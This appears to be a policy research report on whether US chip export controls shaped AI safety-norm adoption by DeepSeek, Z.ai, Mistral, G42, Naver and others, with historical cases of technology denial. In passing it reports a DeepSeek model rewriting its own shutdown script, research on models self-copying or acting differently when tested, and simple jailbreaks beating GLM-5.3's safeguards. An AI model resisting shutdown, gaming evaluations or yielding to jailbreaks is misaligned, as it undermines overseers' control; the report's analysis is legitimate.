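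None of this puts DeepSeek on rung 4, which requires a named outsider to have had access before the public did. DeepSeek released the model on August 13, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), and Concordia published its assessment in late November. Concordia may have started work before the release, but at least its comparison with GLM-5.3 must have come afterward, because Z.ai announced that model only on August 14.

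Concordia found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. By that measure, DeepSeek's new policy would have placed the model in L1 throughout and let the company release it without asking the committee. The stricter tiers will apply only when DeepSeek takes the open-weight lead in a dangerous capability, and nobody has yet seen the company use them.

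### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai held back a model's weights on safety grounds in 2026, though only for two weeks. When it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the model was first released only to trusted partners. Z.ai then missed its planned date for releasing the weights, which may mean that the extra evaluation was more than a formality, though software releases are often delayed for other reasons. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the weights came out on August 28, after what the company described as two additional weeks of comprehensive safety assessment.

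A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that Chinese practice on open-weight risk is "becoming more sophisticated".

The delay still does not reach rung 5, because as of June Z.ai had published no framework to tie it to. Voluntary delays without a framework should have their own column, because they show that a developer is willing to give something up, which a signed pledge does not show.

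GLM-5.3 does change Z.ai's code on rung 3, where there was no public evidence in June. In a section of the model card titled "Emergent Cyber Capability", Z.ai acknowledges that these skills developed faster than it expected. The score on ExploitBench, a dangerous-capability test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4. A question writer would have to decide whether the clock starts when the partners get access or when the weights are released, and whether figures that also serve as advertising should count. The card supports a reasonable "yes" for cyber risk but provides no evidence on biological or chemical risk.

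The extra two weeks do not seem to have produced strong protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the comparison, but its figures are specific and others can check them. The license also adds little protection, because it requires a security review only from organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service.

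### China's own rules, tests and pledges

China's domestic rules for AI developers predate DeepSeek's policy by several years. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess the security of their services and file them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The assessments largely cover content, including political content, and data handling. Because only the company and the regulator see them, a developer can do a lot of mandatory testing and still appear among SemiAnalysis's 813 releases with no disclosure.

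The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese "AI safety" document may be about data leaks, hacked servers, rogue models or all three.

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes the broadest of these documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version came out in September 2024, the second a year later, and version 3.0 in 2026. The committee lists loss of human control and help with weapons among the risks, alongside harmful content and leaked data. The framework is guidance that sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and it does not replace a developer's own framework on rung 2. It is mainly useful to forecasters as an early sign of what Chinese regulators may later require.

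The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the latest round, whose five categories are models, development platforms, applications, the use of AI for security work, and infrastructure. The individual tests range from the safety of coding models to that of AI smartphones. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the newsletter, has compared several Chinese safety benchmarks and judged CAICT's the clear standout for regular updates. In an earlier issue, *Abandoned?*, he examined whether three such benchmarks had continued past their first editions. Testing is voluntary, but companies have a commercial reason to take part because a good score helps them sell. However, a test of smartphone security does not count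 toward rung 3, and a CAICT test counts toward rung 4 only if it takes place before release and covers severe risks.

Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had also started work on a benchmark. It is meant to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are ordinary product problems. If these remain its focus, the benchmark will draw developers' attention away from severe risks.

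The industry's own pledge dates from December 2024, and the commitments framework that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have signed grew out of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released open reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. Chinese companies therefore made their first collective safety promises just as they were starting to catch up, two years after the United States first restricted their access to chips.

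The closest domestic equivalent to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The LessWrong essay describes the framework as detailed but treats it as weak evidence about Chinese companies, on the grounds that the laboratory is not a frontier developer. That objection was fair when no leading company used the framework, but it is weaker now that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in the framework's version 2.0.

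Coded on the ladder as of early December 2026, the two best-documented Chinese developers look like this:

| Rung | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed pledge | Yes, in its localized Chinese form | Yes, at Seoul and in China |
| 2. Published framework | Yes, since December 3 | No, as of June |
| 3. Results at or before launch | No public evidence, but promised for future model cards | Yes for GLM-5.3's weights, on cyber risk only |
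| 4. Outside testing before release | No public evidence; Concordia AI published after release | No public evidence |
| 5. Release delayed under the framework | No | No, but a two-week voluntary delay |

DeepSeek and Z.ai took steps at different levels, DeepSeek with the better document and Z.ai with the only delay. Neither should be treated as representative of Alibaba, ByteDance or the other five in SemiAnalysis's count, for which there is less evidence.

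### Three readings of the same evidence

Safety norms may have spread to China despite the chip controls, and the content of DeepSeek's policy supports this reading. The policy names almost the same four risks as the European Union's code of practice for the AI Act, though the code adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. Both documents also use the terms "systemic risk" and "safety margin". Chinese companies would be unlikely to arrive at such a similar list of risks by chance.

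Chinese research on AI safety also resembles Western work. Concordia's database shows Chinese AI safety papers rising from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Many of them closely match Western studies, for example on whether models can copy themselves or behave differently when they recognize a test. The newsletter Inferential Gap likewise traces the safety thinking of one influential person, Tang Jie of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, to American AI leaders and to research ideas from American labs.

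However, similar wording doesn't show why a company adopted it. DeepSeek may have learned from foreign researchers, or it may want to keep customers in Europe, where the law now requires documents like this one. Both count as norm diffusion, but DeepSeek might keep norms it was persuaded of after a further break with the West, whereas it would drop norms it adopted only for the European market if it lost that market. The timing also suggests foreign influence, since OpenAI and Anthropic both announced slowdowns in the weeks before December 3, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a company does not set up a seven-member committee and write twelve pages of policy in a few days.

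On the second reading, domestic regulation was the main influence. The ethics committee is good evidence for this, because China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology call for committees with the same name and the same minimum of seven members. DeepSeek seems to have taken its list of risks from abroad and its procedure from Chinese law, a fairly pure case of localization. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes the domestic case in its title. "Mythos" is the Anthropic model that first built sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

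Yet when GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with comparable skills, arrived, Beijing did not visibly block its release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* had described three possible responses: let the company release the model with minimal intervention, give ministries and trusted firms access first, or keep it secret inside labs and government. The actual release came closest to minimal intervention. Partners got access first, but two weeks later anyone could download the model. Domestic regulation also explains private testing much better than it explains publication. Nothing in the Chinese system obviously required DeepSeek to put its policy on a public website or to let Concordia publish the shutdown results.

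The third reading is that Chinese companies have adopted the norms only on paper. SemiAnalysis's count fits this reading, as do the weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek policy that would not have restricted the release of the company's current flagship. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, doubts whether any AI company will keep such promises once safety conflicts with profit. But Z.ai gave up two weeks in a fast market, and DeepSeek paid for an evaluation that produced bad headlines. Though small, these sacrifices count against this reading because companies that adopted the norms only for show would have avoided them.

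The evidence so far suggests that foreign ideas supplied most of the content of China's safety norms, that Chinese institutions shaped the procedure, and that what the companies do lags well behind what they have written. This doesn't settle how denial affected the norms, because nobody can observe a China that kept its access to chips. The norms may have spread despite the controls, but less than they would have without them.

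Several events in the next year or two would help to separate the readings.

- The earliest is DeepSeek's next major release. The company has promised a model card that confirms the assessment and summarizes the results. If the card comes out without them, the paper-only reading gains a lot. If it has real figures for all four risks, DeepSeek reaches rung 3.
- A DeepSeek model that beats every open-weight rival in a dangerous skill would put the L2 conditions to work for the first time. Holding back its weights would look like compliance, but a company also earns more from a model that customers can use only on its servers. A published risk analysis would point to safety. If DeepSeek withheld harmless models at the same time, revenue would be the better explanation.
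- The order in which the other eight developers in SemiAnalysis's count publish frameworks would help to tell foreign influence from domestic rules. If those with many customers abroad go first and no Chinese regulation has changed, foreign norms or foreign law are probably responsible. If all eight publish within months of a new Chinese requirement, including those that sell almost entirely at home, the regulator is.
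- Outsiders can repeat Concordia's tests on downloaded weights without asking DeepSeek's permission. If the next model resists attacks no better than V4 Pro did with its guardrails off, the policy will have changed the paperwork more than the models.

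## Measuring the starting point in programs with access to American technology

Chinese developers publish few safety results, but to tell whether chip controls are the reason, we need to know how much developers with American chips publish. If French, Emirati and Korean developers publish no more than Chinese ones, the cause is probably something other than the controls.

The comparison group is Mistral in France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the UAE, HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, Naver and its competitors in South Korea, Sarvam in India, and Apertus in Switzerland. These programs rely heavily on American hardware. India's national computing facility had 38,000 AI processors in early 2026, and Joshi notes that American firms supplied all of them.

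Measures such as the chip licensing for the UAE and the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models have interrupted the group's access. Because these programs have also experienced a little denial, comparing them with China will probably understate the effect of denial.

### Promises made at Seoul

The Seoul commitments offer the fairest test, because all sixteen original signatories had the same deadline for publishing a framework. Of the twelve publishers listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, two, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the sixteen. The other ten divide like this:

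| Home of the signatory | Signed at Seoul | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 7 |
| Other countries with access to American chips | 6 | 3 |
| China | 1 | 0 |

Cohere, G42 and Naver kept the promise. Mistral, Samsung and TII did not.

A foreign signatory with access therefore had about an even chance of publishing a framework. With only six companies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent. If the true rate is 50 percent for all signatories outside the United States, Z.ai was as likely to lack a framework as to have one.

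American companies did better, but access to chips can't explain why, since the six foreign companies had it too. The American signatories included the developers of the strongest models, who also had the most journalists and legislators watching them.

### G42 and its neighbors in the Gulf

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is the clearest adopter in the comparison group. It announced its frontier safety framework on February 6, 2025, just before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the Seoul commitments (G42, 2025). METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates such frameworks, helped write it.

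The framework sets thresholds for help with biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks. A model's risk determines which of four levels of deployment safeguards it needs, from basic measures up to what G42 calls "maximum safety protocols". Four separate security levels cover the theft of weights, and only a model at the lowest level is a candidate for open release. These provisions are enough for rung 2 of the adoption ladder.

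It is harder to establish whether the framework is still in force. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), from October of that year, lists it among the group's six governing policies and makes a committee responsible for approving frontier uses before deployment. METR still counted it two months later, so it was in force at the end of 2025, at least on paper.

But several parts of the framework were not yet operating. G42 wrote that it "will conduct" annual external audits and that its top oversight council was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had done little so far. The report also describes a threshold for autonomous decision-making, but G42's website lists autonomy only as a possible future addition. Either G42 extended the framework or someone summarized it loosely.

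G42 promised to update the report every year, so a second edition was due around October 2026, when the framework was scheduled to be in its third and last phase. An edition with the results of an outside audit would show that people are using the framework. If G42 has let the report lapse, a forecaster should lower the probability that the company still follows the framework.

G42 has also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, which Intelligent CIO Middle East describes as an open platform for measuring models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. G42 would reach rung 3 if it posted results there for one of its own models by launch day. A leaderboard that mainly ranks other developers' models is useful, but it does not count toward that rung.

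G42 has obvious reasons to look trustworthy abroad. Its chips come from American suppliers, it founded a responsible-AI institute with Microsoft, and it says it sorts its systems by risk in line with the EU's AI Act. The framework may therefore owe more to Washington's power to withdraw G42's access to American technology than to the access itself.

TII operates in the same city as G42 and signed the same pledge, but it has no framework on METR's list. It makes the Falcon models, which Joshi mistakenly attributes to G42. Anyone who repeats this error when coding the data will credit Falcon with a framework that its developer never published. Because the two developers differ, a forecast has to name the developer rather than treat the UAE as a single unit.

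HUMAIN, the Saudi state-backed AI company, was founded in 2025, too late to sign the commitments at Seoul, although other companies joined them later. METR lists no framework from HUMAIN. Mistral announced a partnership with HUMAIN in August 2026. If HUMAIN deploys Mistral's models, its safety practice will depend partly on a supplier that has no published framework either.

### South Korea's contest and its AI law

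Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, published its framework in June 2024, a few weeks after the government co-hosted the Seoul summit. The framework covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. Naver committed to evaluating its most advanced models every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold.

METR still listed the document in December 2025, which shows that it was public but not that Naver was following it. A company on a three-month schedule since mid-2024 should have completed about ten rounds of evaluation by the end of 2026, so one dated result from any recent round would be better evidence than another copy of the policy. Until one is found, the right code for rung 2 is "yes, as of December 2025".

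Naver's framework also no longer covers the country's flagship effort, a government contest to build a national model from scratch. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver's team for reasons unrelated to safety, in part because its model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Naver was the only contestant with a safety framework on METR's list. None of the three remaining contestants, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage, signed at Seoul.

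The AI Basic Act, which took effect the same month, does little to fill the gap. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but its implementing decree limits this duty to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Even SK Telecom's A.X K1 falls far short of that threshold, so a Korean developer would have to greatly increase its training compute before the law required anything resembling a frontier framework.

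The act can't explain Naver's framework either, because the National Assembly passed it six months after Naver published. The summit is the likelier cause. Naver published just after a summit at home and G42 just before one abroad, which suggests that a public deadline at a meeting of heads of government can prompt a company to publish. It doesn't always do so, since Mistral missed the deadline for the Paris summit, which was held in its home city.

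### Mistral, the hardest case

Mistral is a borderline case of a sovereign AI program because it is a private company. But CSET places it at the center of France's attempt at a "third way" between the American and Chinese technology stacks, and the company markets itself on European independence.

Mistral is also the only developer in the comparison group whose latest model comes near the open-weight frontier. In August, CNAS described every sovereign model in its index that was built from scratch as far behind. In October, Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time. According to Mistral, the model solved 93 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions, and ranked among the top five in the world on a cybersecurity index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids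 de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that outside tests supported the cybersecurity claims but exposed weaknesses in programming. Mistral can no longer excuse a lack of testing on the grounds that its models are too weak.

Its position on the ladder, rung by rung:

- **Rung 1** is a yes, from Seoul.
- **Rung 2** was a no on June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute recorded no published framework. Its reviewers added that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.
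- **Rung 3** is a yes for Large 4 on cyber risk only. Mistral published the scores to advertise the model, but Z.ai got credit for similar figures on GLM-5.3, and the same rule has to apply to both.
- **Rung 4** is unclear. Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave security companies, partners and "state authorities" a version with reduced moderation to attack. It did not name them in the announcement, and anyone could use the public preview from the same day. The test would count for the weights, but not for the preview, if Mistral identified one of the testers.
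- **Rung 5** is a no. Three weeks passed between the preview and the weights, but Mistral had announced that schedule in advance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the company used the time for extra training, which raised the model's scores.

Mistral's customers may be pushing it toward weaker safety norms. On one test, a model has to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral's Large 4 scored 82 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to try. Mistral presents those refusals as a flaw in its rivals, with some justification, because defenders often have to prove that a vulnerability is real before anyone will fix it. But attackers can use the same capability, and nobody can withdraw it once the weights are public.

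*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) likewise describes a bet that "sovereignty" will win customers. For these buyers, a framework that might lead Mistral to withhold its next model is another way to lose access. Demand for sovereign AI can therefore directly discourage developers from reaching the top rung.

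Mistral does offer another kind of safety product, a small open model called Shieldstral, released in August, that detects unsafe content. This fits the company's view that customers should choose their own safeguards. The release doesn't show what Mistral would do if a model became too dangerous for some customers to have.

### When European law starts to bind

Europe leads on AI safety law, but its top AI company came last in the index, a contrast the Future of Life Institute calls "European dissonance." Much of this contrast is due to the law's thresholds.

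The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes duties to identify, assess, reduce and report risks throughout a model's life, but only for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

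Mistral classifies its previous flagship, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. Under that classification, Mistral could sign the code, as it did in 2025, without being required to produce a safety framework.

Large 4 has probably changed that. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, the number of training tokens D that would bring it to the threshold is

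D = 10²⁵ / (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 34 trillion

Mistral has not said how many tokens it trained on. Thirty-four trillion would be more than three times as many as A.X K1 was trained on, but some open-weight developers have used that many.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, and large training runs achieve perhaps a third of the maximum:

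3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

At that speed, the cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks. Flagship training runs often take two or three months, so Large 4's training more likely than not exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

If it is, Mistral has to give the European Commission a framework, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. The effect of legal pressure is unusually easy to isolate in Mistral's case because its chip supply and leadership have not changed, and its leaders were still asking for simpler regulation in the company's policy playbook for Europe. If a framework appears in 2027, the law is by far the most likely reason.

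A forecaster could still get the question wrong by misreading what the law requires. The code requires companies to show their full frameworks to the regulator but to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral could therefore comply fully without changing its website.

### Programs built for other purposes

Most sovereign programs have no reason to think about frontier safety norms. Sarvam, which the Indian government supports, builds models for the country's 22 national languages. Joshi describes rural patients using them over WhatsApp to get medical advice and book appointments. The main danger in that use is bad medical advice. Sarvam could test for it thoroughly and still be on the bottom rung, because the ladder measures only practices aimed at severe risks.

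Apertus comes from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took roughly

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little under two-thirds of the European threshold. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout. A published analysis of bioweapons risk would add little to a translation tool. Both Sarvam and Apertus are fairly coded as "never adopted", which does not imply that either refused.

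The same priorities appear in the policy debate. Carnegie Endowment and Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop on June 17, 2026, concludes that debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic or large-scale threats. Governments worry about dependence on foreign suppliers, foreign companies extracting value from their data, and political subordination. Many see cross-border cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents as remote. In poorer economies, the recognized risks are lost jobs in the informal sector and cheaper labor in global supply chains.

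The American order blocking Anthropic's Fable model illustrates the gap. The US government acted because it considered the model dangerous, but the main reaction abroad was alarm that the United States had a "kill switch". The order mostly strengthened the case for sovereign AI instead of spreading concern about dangerous capabilities.

The memo draws on research by the two institutions and a discussion among experts from universities, industry and civil society, not on a survey of governments. The workshop also took place while the order was still in force, when participants were bound to be thinking about dependence. Even so, the finding fits the developers' records, since most developers have never taken a step on the ladder. Carnegie Endowment and Stanford also expect that attitudes could shift if widely available models start to cause serious harm across borders, such as failures in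 critical infrastructure. A forecaster should therefore raise the probability of adoption after a major incident, especially one that hits a country with its own program.

Put together, the comparison group looks like this:

| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Likely main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | No, as of June 2026 | Customers so far, European law from Large 4 onward |
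| G42 | Yes | Yes, as of December 2025 | American suppliers and foreign partners |
| TII | Yes | No, as of December 2025 | Unclear |
| HUMAIN | No | Not on METR's list | Unclear |
| Naver | Yes | Yes, as of December 2025 | The Seoul summit |
| SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage | No | Not on METR's list | The rules of the national contest |
| Sarvam | No | Not on METR's list | Indian languages and public services |
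| Apertus | No | Not on METR's list | Domestic uses well short of the frontier |

### Comparing the index scores

The AI Safety Index makes it possible to compare denied and supplied companies by a common measure. In the Summer 2026 edition, where scores can run from 0 to 4.3, the three Chinese companies scored 0.88 (Z.ai), 0.87 (Alibaba Cloud) and 0.47 (DeepSeek):

(0.88 + 0.87 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.74

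Mistral scored 0.33, and xAI, an American company that can buy any chip it can afford, scored 0.65. Both had access to American technology but scored below the Chinese average, so access alone does not produce adoption of safety norms.

The six companies with access to American technology average 1.54, about twice the Chinese figure, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for nearly all of the difference. The other three (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77, practically the same as the Chinese companies. Being one of the three leaders seems to matter far more than being able to buy chips, although the chips may have helped those three become leaders.

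The overall scores also slightly overstate the Chinese companies' adoption of frontier safety norms, because they count current harms, a category that includes ordinary safety benchmarks and has little to do with those norms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- in that category, while xAI got an F after its Grok chatbot produced sexual images of real people, including minors. In the two categories closest to the ladder, risk assessment and safety frameworks, xAI's grades convert to an average of 0.85, compared with about 0.23 for the Chinese companies and zero for Mistral.

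Nine companies are too few to establish the effect of denying access to American technology. Of the 84 possible groups of three companies, 10 have an average of 0.74 or lower, so three companies picked at random would do at least as badly as China's about 12 percent of the time.

The companies also differ in too many other ways. The leaders are bigger and have stronger models to worry about. The companies face different laws, and the Future of Life Institute attributes most of Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies themselves. Leadership may matter most. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and chip policy is not the reason for that. Mistral is the only foreign company with access in the index, so the results for that group depend on one company and the opinions of the people who run it.

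Mistral and DeepSeek are a closer match. Both release open weights, and on the coding results that Mistral published at launch, Large 4 was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813. Mistral trained on the latest Nvidia chips, which the United States denies to DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek published a framework in December 2026, and Mistral had none when the institute last looked in June. If Mistral has still not published one, DeepSeek is a rung ahead, which counts against the view that denial by itself keeps developers from adopting safety norms. But this is only one pair, and European law could bring Mistral up to the same rung within months.

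## Choosing historical cases of denial and timing the catch-up

Older cases can show what a decade or two of denial does to a program. Governments have refused each other bombs, rocket engines and computers since the 1940s, and we know how many of these cases turned out. We can't learn this by comparing today's companies, because the United States began restricting China's chip supply only in 2022.

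A forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. People arguing about denial tend to pick the cases that suit them. Those who think it backfires mention Britain's atomic bomb, and those who think it gains time mention Soviet computers.

### Building the class

The rule for including cases has to be set before anyone looks at the outcomes. It could cover every case in which a government-backed program wanted a particular foreign technology, a supplier state deliberately withheld it or pressed others to withhold it, and the program tried to make its own. This is better than "countries that built their own after a supplier cut them off," which includes only successes.

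It helps to draw cases from a catalogue compiled for another purpose, since people remember the famous ones best. For nuclear weapons, *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one (16 in another summary of the paper) and ten that got deliverable weapons. The base rate for getting weapons is therefore 32 percent (10/31) among countries that explored a program and 59 percent (10/17) among those that launched one. A forecaster has to decide which group the present case belongs to. These figures also aren't specific to denial, since they include the United States, which had no supplier to refuse it.

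For rocket engines and supercomputers, a forecaster will probably have to assemble the list by hand. Each case then goes onto a coding sheet:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| What the supplier denied | The finished product, the parts, the know-how, or all three |
| Earlier wish for autonomy | Dated evidence that the government wanted its own version before the denial |
| Other suppliers | Who else offered the technology and at what price, and whether the program could copy or steal it |
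| Years to a working substitute | Time from the denial until a home-built version did the job the import would have done, or time elapsed if none did |
| Cost | Money and staff, compared with the price of the import |
| Remaining gap | Distance from the leader's best on the day the substitute first worked |

### Two bombs that followed broken partnerships

Britain lost access to American nuclear secrets in August 1946, when the US Atomic Energy Act stopped Americans from sharing them with any country. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton calls this strategy "develop and deny" and dates its end to 1954. Britain exploded its first bomb on October 3, 1952, six years and two months after the act.

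Few nuclear weapons programs have started from a better position than Britain's. Britain had given the wartime American project considerable support, as Wellerstein notes in *Nuclear proliferation*, and some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and came home knowing roughly how to make one. Britain still lagged behind the United States, which exploded its first hydrogen device four weeks after the British test.

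China's bomb also came after years of Soviet help. In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China it would not deliver a promised sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, 5.3 years after the Soviet refusal and 4.2 years after the withdrawal. But China had decided in early 1955 to build a bomb, and Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, writes that Soviet aid enabled it to do so. Counted from that decision, the bomb took nearly ten years.

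These two programs therefore took four to six years to finish a bomb, not to develop one from nothing. A careful coder would add a seventh field to the sheet to record help received before the cutoff.

### India's rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns hydrogen and oxygen that stay liquid only at extremely low temperatures. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) needed one to put two-tonne communications satellites into high orbit. In January 1991 it signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, for two finished engine stages and the technology to make more.

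The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among supplier states to restrict rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. It imposed sanctions on both agencies in May 1992. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) recounts that Russia, which had inherited the contract, told India on July 16, 1993 that it could not transfer the technology. India's own engine first flew successfully on January 5, 2014. Catching up therefore took about 21 years, or more precisely 21.7 years from the sanctions or 20.5 from the Russian notice.

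India had wanted its own engine long before the denial. Frontline, an Indian news magazine, traces the first studies to 1971, and ISRO had a project report for a 12-tonne-thrust engine ready when it chose to import instead. ISRO also tried other suppliers, but Japan refused and talks with the United States failed. France asked for 1,000 crore rupees (ten billion), more than the 756 crore the Indian government later approved for the whole rocket project. About a decade earlier, ISRO had turned down an offer of the same technology from the French manufacturer for one crore.

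It is hard to say how much of the 21 years to blame on Washington. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* calls the denial a major reason for the delay but warns against playing the victim, because the technical problems were severe. A flight with the Indian engine failed in 2010 when a fuel pump shut down, and fixing the problems took more than three years. The police also arrested Nambi Narayanan, a senior propulsion engineer, on suspicion of spying in 1994. The Supreme Court cleared him in 1998, and he says his arrest delayed the rockets by several years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal curbs hit cryogenic engine project*.

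The denial was also incomplete, because Russia still sold India seven finished stages. ISRO flew the first in April 2001, though the engine underperformed. India could therefore launch with a cryogenic engine almost 13 years before it could build a working one, and a coder should record the two dates separately.

### India's supercomputer

India's PARAM supercomputer took only about four years from decision to delivery. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, cites delays in getting an American Cray machine as a major reason the government decided in 1987 to build its own. A new center, C-DAC, started work in August 1988 with about $12 million for three years. It delivered a 256-processor machine in August 1991, on time and within budget.

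C-DAC was fast partly because the United States had denied India complete supercomputers but not the parts. Its engineers designed the system and wrote over a million lines of software, but they bought the chips abroad, which today's AI chip controls aim to prevent. The machine had a theoretical peak of one gigaflop (a billion calculations per second) and reached a tenth to a fifth of that on real programs. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that the project took 37 crore rupees and 300 person-years, when an advanced Cray cost up to 30 crore.

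Critics and supporters of US export controls both thought India's PARAM supercomputer proved them right. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) quotes a Cray executive who said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. The anti-proliferation campaigner Gary Milhollin replied that India's need to develop its own machine "vindicates our policy". They were judging PARAM by different standards. By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, but that Cray used 11-year-old technology, and PARAM was still far behind Cray's best machines.

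The Cray sale in Auerbach's article collapsed in December 1992, more than a year after C-DAC delivered PARAM, so the program could have been a response to the earlier delays but not to the collapse.

### Satellite navigation and encryption

Two popular examples of backfire don't belong in the timing calculation. The first is satellite navigation, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, and the system began offering services in December 2016, almost 18 years later. China approved BeiDou in 1994 and had regional service in 2012 and global coverage in 2020.

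Galileo and BeiDou now rival GPS, but Europe and China kept using GPS while they built them. Until 2000 the United States deliberately blurred the civilian signal, and it kept the most precise signal for its own military and its allies, so this was partial denial at most. The case therefore can't show how fast a program catches up after a cutoff.

The American encryption controls of the 1990s covered software whose main methods researchers had published in the 1970s. Because the know-how was already public, programmers abroad needed almost no time to write a working substitute. Two programmers in Australia released a free encryption library, SSLeay, in 1995. This case is a good guide to how quickly others can reproduce a published algorithm, but not to how quickly they can catch up in anything that needs a factory.

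### Soviet computing

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which listed the technologies members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Computers were a central target, and the Soviet Union never caught up. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the Soviet lag at three years for internal memory and more than ten for the best magnetic storage, and predicted that the lag would grow slightly. An American company had delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the agency did not expect a Soviet one before 1985.

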